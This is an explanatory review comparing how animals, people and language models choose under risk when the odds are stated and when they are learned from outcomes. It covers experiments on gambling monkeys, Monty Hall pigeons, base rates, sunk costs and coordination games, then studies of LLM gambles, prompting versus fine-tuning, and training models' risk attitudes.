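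Practice can also change how an animal responds to its last outcome. Laboratory monkeys are more likely to gamble after a win than after a loss, and only extensive training removes this habit. *Sex and Age Differences in Decision-Making Under Risk* reports a similar tendency among wild macaques in Bali that were new to the task, more in juveniles than in older animals. The age of the monkeys in a small sample could therefore affect a comparison between species.

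### How much the teaching method explains

A rough calculation suggests that the way subjects learn the odds explains about a quarter to a third of the difference between how often people and monkeys gamble. In the 2004 experiment, students who read the odds chose the gamble over a sure gain 42% of the time, averaged over the two problems of this kind. The monkeys in Xu and Kralik's first two experiments gambled 82% of the time on average, 40 percentage points more often. The students who learned from experience in 2004 averaged 54%, so the change of format accounts for 12 of those 40 points.

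The doors experiment, with 238 students, found a similar effect. Compared with descriptions, doors raised gambling on gains relative to losses by about 18 points. If the two rates moved by equal amounts in opposite directions, experience increased gambling on gains by about 9 points.

These figures come from different problems, and the average of 54% combines shifts in opposite directions. For a gamble with a rare large prize, having people learn from experience would make them differ more from the monkeys. The estimate therefore applies to a similar mix of problems and could change a great deal with a different mix.

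The procedure could account for all of the remaining 28 to 31 points, so they are not a measure of a difference between species either. A longer wait between choices was enough to make two monkeys risk-neutral, and the foraging task made three monkeys cautious. This evidence comes from very few animals, however.

Better evidence for species differences comes from studies in which both species learn the task in the same way, but even these have conflicting results. Lacombe and colleagues describe three earlier studies in which chimpanzees and bonobos had to learn the odds of a single risky cup. In the first, chimpanzees chose the risky cup 64% of the time and bonobos 28%. In the second, the rates were about 40% and 30%, and in the third, both species chose it 57% of the time.

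## What happens in other tasks when people learn by trial and error, as animals must?

Pigeons have done better than college students on two well-known probability problems, while people have often seemed better than other primates at coordinating with a partner. When researchers gave people these tasks the way animals get them, with few instructions and an outcome after every choice, some of these differences shrank or disappeared. One difference depended on what the subjects had learned before the experiment.

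### The Monty Hall problem

The problem is named after the host of an American game show. A prize is hidden behind one of three closed doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors, always one without the prize. The contestant can then stay with the first door or switch to the other closed one.

The first pick is right one time in three, and then staying wins. The other two times, the prize is behind one of the two remaining doors and the host has to open the empty one, so switching wins. Switching therefore has a 2/3 probability of winning, and staying has a 1/3 probability.

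Most people who read the problem believe the chances are equal, and they stay with their first choice. *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas* (Watzek, Whitham and colleagues, 2018) reports that an average of about 86% stayed across 13 earlier studies. The mathematician Paul Erdős rejected his colleagues' explanations of the answer and accepted it only after he saw a computer simulate the game.

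In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, Herbranson and Schroeder (2010) trained six pigeons on a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys instead of doors. A pigeon pecked one of three white keys. After a second of darkness, that key and one other lit up green, and a peck on the correct one earned grain. The pigeons switched to the other key on 36% of trials on the first day and on 96% on day 30, after more than 2,500 trials.

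Six students then did the same task on a touch screen. The researchers told them to choose among three white squares, then between two green ones, and to earn as many points as they could. They did not mention doors or prizes. Over 200 trials, the students' switching rate rose from 57% in the first 50 to 66% in the last 50. Both species had learned from outcomes, so the final difference of about 31 percentage points between them can't be due to one learning from a description and the other from experience.

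Herbranson and Schroeder point out that the students switched about as often as switching won. Choosing each option in proportion to how often it pays is called probability matching, and it is a poor strategy. Someone who switches on 2/3 of trials wins

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

or about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who always switches. But the students' average doesn't show that any one of them matched. Its 95% interval runs from 45% to 86%, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between students. Some may have switched almost every time and others about half the time.

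The pigeons may also have faced an easier problem than the students. By the last day, each started at least 94% of trials on the same outer key. A pigeon that always starts on the left only has to learn that the left key, once it turns green, leads to a reward less often than the other green key, whereas a student who varies the first pick has to relate every second choice to the first. Watzek and colleagues describe a later experiment that fits this explanation. When Zentall, Case and Collins made the first choice for the pigeons, the birds never switched more often than chance.

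Watzek and colleagues gave students even less instruction. They told 100 students only how to move a cursor and which sounds meant right and wrong. The typical student then made almost 500 choices. The students soon switched on most trials, and so did 24 capuchin monkeys and seven rhesus macaques. The students switched slightly more often than the capuchins and learned to do so earlier.

Afterwards, these students and others who had done an unrelated task read the classic problem on paper. Of the 162 who did not already know it, only 20% chose to switch, and practice on the computer version made no clear difference. This gap between reading and experience is far larger than the usual one for gambles. However, a described gamble states the odds of winning, while the written Monty Hall problem describes the host's procedure and leaves readers to work out the odds themselves. Much of the gap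 probably arises because that reasoning is difficult.

Watzek and colleagues suggest that even a few sentences of instruction can lead people to reason about the task instead of following the feedback. Students from the same university had switched much less consistently in an earlier study by Klein and colleagues, who told them that the computer would reveal more about where the prize was not. But five of the seven macaques had also been in that study, and they too switched more consistently in the new one. The macaques received no verbal instructions in either study, so something else must have helped them. The new task had a simpler display, with a border around the first choice, and the macaques had practised a similar task at least six years before.

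The pigeons' advantage over students also depends on the procedure, even when both species learn by trial and error. In another computerised version, by Mazur and Kahlbaugh, pigeons and students both switched on about 70% of trials.

### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is in general, such as the share of taxis in a city that are blue. People often give it too little weight when they also have evidence about the particular case. Suppose that 67% of the taxis are blue and 33% are green, and that a witness says a green taxi caused an accident. The witness identifies each colour correctly only half the time, so the testimony is worthless. Bayes' rule gives

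P(blue) = (0.67 × 0.5) / (0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.67

but people tend to answer 50%.

Fantino (2012), in *Optimal and Non-optimal Behavior Across Species*, describes how his laboratory turned this into a task without words. A blue or green light, called the sample, takes the place of the witness. After it turns off, the subject chooses between a blue and a green light. Blue is correct 67% of the time whatever the sample was, so the subject should always choose blue.

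People chose green after a green sample on 56% of trials. As a result, they succeeded on about 48% of those trials, when they could have succeeded on 67%. They kept making this error over 400 trials, even when it cost them money, and it faded only gradually over 1,600, whereas pigeons chose optimally.

Fantino's explanation is that people have had years of practice at matching things that look alike, from childhood games onwards, and laboratory pigeons have not. His group tested this in both species. When the sample was a vertical or horizontal line instead of a colour, so that it matched neither choice, people no longer neglected the base rate. When the sample was the word "blue" or "green", they neglected the base rate again. The researchers also gave pigeons more than 100 sessions in which choosing the matching colour was always rewarded. These pigeons later neglected base rates, as people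 do.

The pigeon experiment is strong evidence because the researchers produced the human error by changing only what the birds had learned. It also shows a limit of matched instructions, because people and pigeons brought different habits to the same task and feedback, and a few hundred trials did not remove the difference.

Learning by experience did not remove the error in people either. Fantino and Navarro (2012) conclude in their review, *Description–experience Gaps*, that people respond similarly to base-rate problems whether they read the figures or learn them from outcomes. The similarity is only approximate, because people estimate a probability in the written taxi problem but make choices in the task with lights.

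### Sunk costs

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, although only future costs and benefits should matter. A 1999 review by Arkes and Ayton found no clear example of this sunk-cost effect in animals.

Navarro and Fantino then designed a task in which pigeons could show the effect. As Fantino describes it, a pigeon pecked a key for food without knowing how many pecks it would need. The number was 10 on half of the trials, 40 on a quarter, and 80 or 160 on the rest. At the start of a trial, the average requirement was 45 pecks. If ten pecks brought no food, the trial was one of the longer ones, and the pigeon needed another 70 pecks on average. It could also peck an "escape" key to start a new trial. A pigeon that escaped whenever ten pecks brought no food would need only about 20 pecks per meal, plus those on the escape key.

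Most pigeons nevertheless continued to the end of every trial when nothing marked the point at which escape became the better choice. When a change in the lights or other stimuli marked that point, all the pigeons learned to escape. Pigeons also persisted more when escape offered a smaller advantage. Adults doing the task on a computer for hypothetical money behaved in much the same way. The supposed difference between the species disappeared once both faced the same task, although the similarity is in the overall pattern and the rewards were very different.

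Fantino and Navarro report that people made better choices in sunk-cost tasks when they had a description as well as experience than when they had experience alone. They report the same for probability learning, where people tend to choose each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded instead of always choosing the better one, and for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other.

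Descriptions probably help more in the sunk-cost task than in gambles whose options have similar expected values, because one choice is clearly better and a person who knows the numbers can work out when to quit. The base-rate result compares description alone with experience alone, so it does not show that descriptions are useless in that task. People might still do better with both.

### Coordinating with a partner

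The Assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt, tests whether two players can settle on the choice that is best for both. Each chooses Stag or Hare without an agreement. Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, used these payoffs:

| Player's choice | Partner chooses Stag | Partner chooses Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 1 | 1 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. If both choose Stag, each gets 4, and if both choose Hare, each gets 1. Hare is safe because it gives 1 whatever the partner does. Stag gives more on average if the partner chooses it more than a quarter of the time. Someone who knew the payoffs and expected the partner to choose at random should therefore play Stag, for an average of 2.

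The researchers designed the procedure for animals, then adapted it for people. Each player handed one of two tokens to an experimenter, who held up both tokens and rewarded the players immediately. The animals received pieces of fruit, and the people received quarters or dollar bills. The 52 students were told that they would make decisions with red and blue chips and might earn quarters, but they were not told the payoffs. The table shows how many pairs settled on Stag, counting only the first ten sessions for the animals.

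| Players | Pairs | Pairs that settled on Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Chimpanzees, Texas | 10 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees, Georgia | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| People | 26 | 5 (19%) |

Two more human pairs came close, with both partners choosing Stag on 29 of 40 rounds. Ten pairs settled on Hare.

Brosnan and colleagues conclude that people did best, followed by chimpanzees and then capuchins, in line with how closely each species is related to people. These counts are too small to establish that order. The combined figure is 14% for chimpanzees and 17% for capuchins, and one more successful chimpanzee pair would reverse the two. The criteria for success also differed, since human pairs had to choose Stag together on at least 75% of rounds, while animal pairs had to do so more often than chance.

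People were faster, since they had only 40 rounds and the animals had 200 or 300. A partition also hid each person's choice from their partner until both had chosen, while the capuchins may have been able to watch each other.

The two groups of chimpanzees differed more than the species did. Both successful pairs came from Georgia, which would happen only about 7% of the time if success were spread at random over the 14 pairs. The Georgia chimpanzees had a long history of cognitive testing, and the most successful pair had previously learned to barter tokens with each other. One of the two pairs kept choosing Stag when a barrier hid the partner's choice, and both pairs chose it with new tokens. As with the pigeons and base rates, earlier training may explain a difference that someone who studied chimpanzees at only one laboratory would attribute to the species.

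Many of the students probably failed because they never discovered the best payoff. In eight of the 26 pairs, the partners never chose Stag together, and all eight pairs settled on Hare. A player who tried Stag alone received nothing and had no way to know that it could pay 4.

Language could have solved this problem in two ways. An experimenter can state the payoffs, and National Geographic's *Playing by the same rules reduces the differences* notes that people in earlier studies chose Stag together more often when they had instructions. Partners can also talk to each other, but only two of the 26 pairs did, although the instructions didn't forbid it. In a later computerised version, people spontaneously used language to coordinate on Stag when the experimenters did not prohibit it. The 2011 experiment can't show how large either benefit is, because it had no group with full instructions.

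### Which differences remained

The psychologist Macphail proposed in 1987 that apparent differences in intelligence between species come from the context of the tasks, such as what the animals can perceive and what reward they work for. Zentall (2021) supports this idea in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* with experiments in which pigeons either showed the ability being tested or had biases like those of people.

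The sunk-cost results fit Macphail's proposal well. The base-rate difference remained when both species were taught the same way in the laboratory, but it seems to come from earlier learning, so it is not good evidence that the two species differ in what they can learn. The evidence on the Monty Hall problem is less clear. Pigeons outperformed students in one matched experiment, but students did at least as well as monkeys in another, and none of these studies compared pigeons with people on the version that students found easiest.

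In the Assurance game, the species still differ most clearly in how they coordinate. According to *Some dogs can find the payoff-dominant outcome in the Assurance game*, capuchins succeeded by matching their partner's choice and failed when they could not see it, whereas rhesus macaques succeeded either way. *Comparative approaches to studying strategy* (2013) draws the same contrast from experiments that used identical methods for all species. A capuchin pair and a human pair can therefore both settle on Stag, although only the human pair could do so without seeing the partner's choice.

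## Do language models choose differently when outcomes are stated and when they are listed?

Conversational language models often choose differently depending on whether a prompt states each option's odds or lists its past payoffs. The choices of the strongest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, change much less. This evidence comes from only a few gambles and models released in 2025 or earlier.

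### Three kinds of prompt

An experimenter can state the odds, list past outcomes, or have the model choose repeatedly, with each result added to the conversation before the next choice. The model's weights stay fixed in all three cases, so "experience" here means text in the prompt.

When outcomes are listed, the prompt contains all of them and the experimenter sets the length of the list, so forgetting between draws and stopping early can't cause a gap between the model's choices in the two formats. The model may still give some parts of the list more weight than others. The closest human equivalent is the group in Klingebiel and Zhu's experiment that read a record of someone else's samples.

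### Twenty models and three gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared stated probabilities with outcome histories. They call the difference in choices the description-history gap. Their questions came from three pairs of options:

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, probability 0.33 | 96, probability 0.34 | 33 | 32.64 |
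| 5,000, probability 0.8 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 7, probability 0.1 | 4, probability 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair appeared as gains and as losses, and in both orders. The prompt asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. For the histories, the researchers drew 20 or 100 random outcomes from each option, making four histories of each length. These variations gave 324 questions, which they put to each model ten times.

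Seven of the 20 models were well-known systems. The researchers class GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning models, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as conversational models. Another seven were open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. The last six were versions of Olmo saved partway through training, so the study covers 14 finished models.

The researchers compared each model with 360 American adults, who each answered six questions, and with *economicus*, an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected value. They measured how similar two choosers were by correlating how often each picked a given option across all versions of the questions.

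With both formats combined, the three well-known reasoning models correlated with *economicus* at 0.86 to 1, and the four conversational models at less than 0.5. People correlated with it at only 0.14. None of the seven models correlated strongly with people. The highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. Noise in the human data may partly explain these low correlations. If the 2,160 human answers were spread evenly over the 54 problems and both orders, each human percentage would be based on about 20 answers and have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

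The order of the options and whether outcomes were gains or losses strongly affected the conversational models but had little effect on the reasoning models. People were more like the reasoning models in this respect.

### The size of the gap

The paper describes the gap for reasoning models in more than one way. Its abstract states that they "behave similarly" in both formats, while its list of findings says that all models have a gap, which is "modest" for reasoning models and considerable for conversational ones. The paper plots the changes in correlation without tabulating them, but it does give numbers for how decisively each model chose. These come from a version of prospect theory with this choice rule:

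P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the values of the two options, and d is decisiveness, which the researchers limited to between 0.01 and 1,000. If the values differ by 0.01 on a scale where the largest payoff is 1, a chooser with a d of 1,000 almost always takes the better option. With a d of 100 it takes the better option 73% of the time, and with a d of 10 only 52%.

| Chooser | Gains, stated | Gains, listed | Losses, stated | Losses, listed |
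|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 460 | 802 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 | 1,000 | 711 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 | 147 | 857 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 221 | 4.8 | 244 | 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat (conversational) | 181 | 11 | 149 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 27 | 2.6 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
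| People | 96 | 7 | 0.01 | 7 |

"Behave similarly" fairly describes GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which stayed highly decisive with lists, while "modest" fits Gemini 2.5 Pro better. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Chat chose fairly consistently when they had the probabilities and much more erratically when they had lists. GPT-4.1 chose almost at random when losses were stated and when gains were listed, so a test in one format would be little help in predicting its choices in the other.

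Neither description fits the open reasoning models. Ge and colleagues call nearly all the gaps among open models "rather dramatic". With lists, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.8 for losses. The Olmo reasoning models remained decisive, but their choices moved away from *economicus*, so their gap is larger than decisiveness alone suggests.

The other parameters are less trustworthy. For GPT-5.1 with stated probabilities, Ge and colleagues estimate a value-function exponent of 0.87 but give a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate. With only three pairs of options, quite different value functions can fit the same choices. The researchers also advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

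Even a model that read lists perfectly would sometimes choose differently in the two formats, because random draws can reverse which option looks better. In the pair with prizes of 7 and 4, the 4 is better under the stated odds, but the 7 would look better in about 41% of 20-draw histories. In the pair with prizes of 100 and 96, the better option would change in about 46% of such histories. Experimenters can avoid this mismatch by stating the frequencies in the list. If 7 appears in three of 20 draws, the matching description is a 15% chance of 7, rather than the 10% used to generate the list.

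Asking for an explanation also changed the models' choices. Most models moved closer to *economicus* when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Claude Haiku moved away from *economicus* with either kind of explanation. A comparison of formats therefore needs to ask for the same kind of explanation in both. In their conference slides, Ge and colleagues warn that a benchmark using only explicit probabilities may overstate how rational a model is.

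### Repeated choice with feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had models choose 100 times between two options, with full feedback after each choice. They ran GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash 40 separate times each on each of four tasks, for every prompt format. They also tested 110 people, who each did one of the tasks. Neither the models nor the people received the probabilities.

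In the "chat" format, earlier results remained in the conversation as past messages. In the "all" format, every new prompt repeated the complete record. The table shows how often each group chose option B.

| Option A | Option B | GPT, chat | GPT, all | Gemini, chat | Gemini, all | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for sure | 1 (probability 0.9) or −10 | 82% | 90% | 85% | 74% | 71% |
| 0 for sure | −1 (probability 0.9) or 10 | 49% | 33% | 14% | 16% | 28% |
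| 6 or 0, even chance | 8 or 0, wins when A wins | 59% | 77% | 67% | 96% | 91% |
| 6 or 0, even chance | 9 or 0, wins when A loses | 51% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the models resembled people. In the first task, most choices went to option B, which usually pays 1 but loses money in the long run because of a rare −10. In the second, most went to the sure 0, although a rare 10 makes option B slightly better. Both patterns look like underweighting of rare events. Models and people also did better when the two options won at the same time than when they won at different times.

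But the models reached these averages differently from people. Horowitz and Plonsky compared each choice with the choice of an imaginary player who always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. Across the four tasks, the models matched this player in 78% to 91% of choices, while people did so in 67%.

These averages are hard to interpret alone, because someone who ignores the last round will still sometimes match the player. In the first task, a person who chose option B 71% of the time regardless of the last result would match it in 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 67% of choices, the same as the figure for people. GPT-4o mini with the complete record would match 82% of the time if it ignored the last result, but it reached 98%. The contrast between people and models is clearest in the last task, where ignoring the previous round gives a match of 50%. People reached 58%, and the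 models reached between 87% and 100%.

A rare outcome also affected models and people for different lengths of time. The models reacted strongly in the next round, but almost all of that reaction was gone one round later. People were least sensitive to the rare outcome three rounds after it occurred, then became more sensitive again. Unlike the models, people also tended to change their choice after any surprise. When option B had just produced the −10, 58% of people who had avoided it switched to it, compared with 48% after it had produced the usual 1.

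In the second task, 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices in the chat format matched a simple rule of staying after a positive payoff and switching otherwise. Almost every payoff in this task is 0 or −1, so a player who follows the rule mostly alternates between the two options. The model chose option B in 49% of rounds, and a risk preference fitted to that figure would mistake this alternation for indifference.

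In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 an altered version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn about four decks from feedback. All five models outperformed 120 people. Li and colleagues interpret their fitted parameters as a sign that the models relied more than people did on accumulated past outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of reacting only to the last one. The study had no group that was told the odds, so it can't show how much stating them would change these models' choices. Its results may also not apply to stronger models.

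Li and colleagues also gave the models a task with stated odds. A coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players saw how many boxes there were of each colour before betting on the colour of the box that held it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had beaten people on the decks, scored below them on this task because it usually bet less than 30% of its points. People bet more as the odds improved, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. The two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of format, but a ranking of the models would depend on which task the researcher used.

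### Can the model estimate odds from a list?

A gap between the two formats may only mean that the model is worse at counting outcomes than at reading probabilities. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) replaced frequencies with raw samples in the prompt, and performance fell sharply as the lists grew. Counting errors can also be irregular. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters with 97% accuracy but lists of 29 with only 17%, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Newer models may count better, but *The Rarity Blind Spot* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still had trouble judging how often features occurred across 40 documents.

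The conversational models in the study by Ge and colleagues were at a disadvantage when the prompt asked only for "A" or "B", because they could not write down any counts before answering. Ge and colleagues also limited each output to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If this limit covered the steps that reasoning models write before they answer, some of the smaller reasoning models may have reached it while working through two lists of 100 outcomes.

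Ge and colleagues argue that the models' capacity for long prompts was not the problem, since many chose more like *economicus* with 100 outcomes than with 20. This is also evidence against counting errors causing the whole gap, because longer lists should be harder to count. But longer lists also represent the true odds better, which could offset some extra counting errors.

An experimenter can test for counting errors by presenting the same sample as a list, a count ("3 of 20 draws paid 7") and a percentage. If the gap disappears once the model has the count, counting errors caused it. The experimenter can also ask the model to report the frequencies before it chooses.

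A model that reports outcomes correctly may still choose badly. The Decoder's *Large language models often struggle with decision-making* describes experiments by JKU Linz and Google DeepMind in which models chose among five, ten or twenty actions over 50 rounds. The models often made poor choices even when they had the information they needed. A test should therefore score a model's estimate and its choice separately.

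### Imitation of human choices

A model might also choose as people do, because its training text describes human choices and includes research on how people treat rare events. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show that such descriptions can easily influence a model. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B about a fictitious experiment in which people accepted or rejected gambles on coin tosses, then offered the models the same gambles.

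Qwen's own loss-aversion coefficient λ averaged 1.74 when the people in the story were loss-averse and about 0.94 when they were gain-seeking. For GPT-4o, the averages were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the number of participants reported in the story from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

Labelling the behaviour as a bias did not prevent the effect. GPT-4o's λ rose from 1.09 with no paper in the prompt to 1.79 with the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion. However, GPT-4o may have been following the prompt's instruction to answer using only the information provided. The experiment with the fictitious results did not have this problem. Both experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about what models copy from their training text.

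Ge and colleagues' results don't fit simple imitation well. People moved closer to *economicus* when they read histories, while all seven of the well-known models moved further from it. A model that copied human choices in each format should have moved in the same direction as people.

Removing the human context is one way to test for imitation. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five models risky choices, first in newly written scenarios and then as mathematical expressions without natural language. If a bias appears in the scenarios but not in the mathematics, the wording probably contributes to it. An experimenter can also ask the model in a separate conversation what most people would choose, then check whether its own choices track that prediction across formats.

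### Recall of famous gambles

Many gambles in this research appear in published papers, often with the percentage of people who chose each option. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), for instance, uses Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. If the question was in a model's training data, the model may repeat the published answer without evaluating the options.

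Recall alone could produce a description-history gap. Papers usually print a gamble with its probabilities, so a model may recognise the stated version. A random list of outcomes from the same gamble is almost certainly new to it. The model would then answer the stated version from memory and work out the listed one, so its choices could differ even if it could handle both formats equally well.

To reduce this risk, Ge and colleagues chose gambles that were similar to classic ones but not identical, though some are very close. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper includes a choice between 2,500 with probability 0.33 and 2,400 with probability 0.34, and dividing both prizes by 25 gives the first pair in Ge and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues went further by rewording their tasks and redesigning the payoffs.

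Changing the structure of a famous problem is a stronger test. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands a particular way, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected value is infinite, yet people offer only modest sums to play. A model's modest bid on the original game could reflect memorized human answers. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests whether a model's bids remain coherent when the game's structure changes.

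Researchers can also test for recall directly. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model the reference and main claim of a study without its data and asked for the effect size. It flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the model's answer fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result. For a gamble, researchers could similarly ask the model what percentage of people chose the risky option in the original experiment.

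Such checks need a comparison with new material. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic judgement, tested whether GPT-6 Luna could pick out the original text of published descriptions from altered versions. It succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, but did equally well with descriptions that had never been published, so something about the altered text must have revealed the answer. A test of gambles could likewise pair each famous problem with a new one that has similar odds and the same difference in expected value. If choices differ more between formats for the famous problems, recall is a likely cause.

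### Later models

More recent models often follow expected value closely when the prompt states the odds. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 99% of gambles worth more than the sure option and 3% of those worth less. The rates were 97% and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 97% and 9% for Grok 4.3, 94% and 10% for Kimi K2.5, and 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mini, one of the two models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested, took 83% of the gambles worth more and 54% of those worth less.

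When the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, the five newer models gambled only 26% to 38% of the time. A change of format could most easily alter their choices in such cases, because expected value favours neither option. However, these trials did not include outcome histories, and no one seems to have repeated either Ge and colleagues' comparison or Horowitz and Plonsky's four tasks on these models.

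## What changes when a choice problem is trained into a model instead of written in its prompt?

A prompt affects only the conversation that contains it, whereas fine-tuning can influence a language model's choices in every later conversation, including choices between gambles that were not in the training data. A fine-tuned model's test results may therefore reflect training that is not described in the prompt.

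### How each route works

A prompted model computes its answer from the text and its existing weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights beforehand, in one of two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs an input with a target answer, such as "B", and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make those that earn more reward more probable. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an adjustment for one gamble can change its answer to another.

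It is tempting to equate prompting with human instruction and fine-tuning with experience. But an experimenter can put the same kind of information in either place:

| Information | In the prompt | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Stated odds | Documents that state the odds |
| Outcomes | An outcome history, or feedback after each choice | Rewards for the model's own choices |
| Example choices | Solved problems | Target answers to many problems |

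Training a model with rewards most resembles how people learn from experience. Like a person at the two buttons, the model tries actions, and its later behaviour depends on what they earned. Training on example choices resembles it least because the model, like a student memorising an answer key, learns which option to pick without ever receiving a payoff.

Memory differs too. A person who reads the odds today may remember them tomorrow, whereas a model needs the prompt again.

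### The same facts by either route

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether a model can use facts equally well when they are in its prompt and when it has been fine-tuned on them. They invented the facts so the model could not already know them, then either put documents containing them in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on those documents. The test questions asked for conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

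One set of documents described fictional celebrities. In training, a name came before a description, such as "Daphne Barrington" before "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model had to choose the name that matched a description from four options. With all the documents in the prompt, it answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although guessing would have given 25%. It always chose names that had come after a description in other training examples.

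The prompt's advantage was smaller for reversing comparisons between made-up things, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. For syllogisms, which require combining two statements, fine-tuning beat guessing, but the prompt did much better.

The richest test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. The prompt had a moderate advantage over fine-tuning, which still produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, the prompt helped very little.

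Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a prompt and asked a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, or to work out what followed from several documents together. They added the model's output to the training data. The fine-tuned model improved a lot and sometimes did better than the model with the documents in its prompt. The added text stated conclusions that the original documents had left implicit, but contained no new information about the invented world.

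The main experiments used only one model, which is now old, and the nonsense words may have made the tasks unusually hard. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents because longer prompts hurt performance. This should have favoured fine-tuning, although the documents repeated many facts.

Like the tasks Lampinen and colleagues tested, which did not include gambles, a choice problem requires a model to combine facts. Suppose a model is trained on one document stating that the left button pays 4 with a probability of 0.8, and another stating that the right button always pays 3. It might complete both sentences correctly and still fail to use them together when choosing a button. Before interpreting its choice as a risk preference, an experimenter should ask it which button can pay 4, what the other one pays and which has the higher expected value.

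### Training a model to seek or avoid risk

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared three ways to change a model's attitude to risk: instructions in the prompt, example choices in the prompt, and further training. They first gave six open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7. A prompt with a risk-taking tone raised its score to 44.6, and a cautious one lowered it to 15.9.

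Prompts had a large effect, but Wang and colleagues found that prompting could not set a precise level of risk tolerance. Example choices in the prompt gave unstable results, and training worked best.

To create the training data, the researchers picked a utility function, which assigns a subjective value to each payoff, and calculated which option a person with that function would choose. For example, with the function √x, the 0.8 chance of $4 is worth 0.8 × √4 = 1.6 and the sure $3 is worth √3 = 1.73, so the target answer is the sure $3. With x², the gamble is worth 12.8 and the sure $3 is worth 9, so the target answer is the gamble. A model trained on many such answers can learn to favor safe or risky options without receiving any payoffs.

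Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report a similar result with investments. Twelve models chose between assets with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and all were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

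A risk score may therefore reflect what a developer trained a model to choose, but it may also depend on the layout of the question. Buchanan and Foster found that a model's preference for an option could change when the option was moved or when a clearly worse third option was added. These changes mattered most when the model was nearly indifferent.

### Self-description after training on choices

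A model that learns from examples to take risks may also start to describe itself as a risk-taker. Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). The training examples favoured risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller sure one, but did not name the pattern or ask the models to describe themselves (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, 2025). When a model was later asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking" (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

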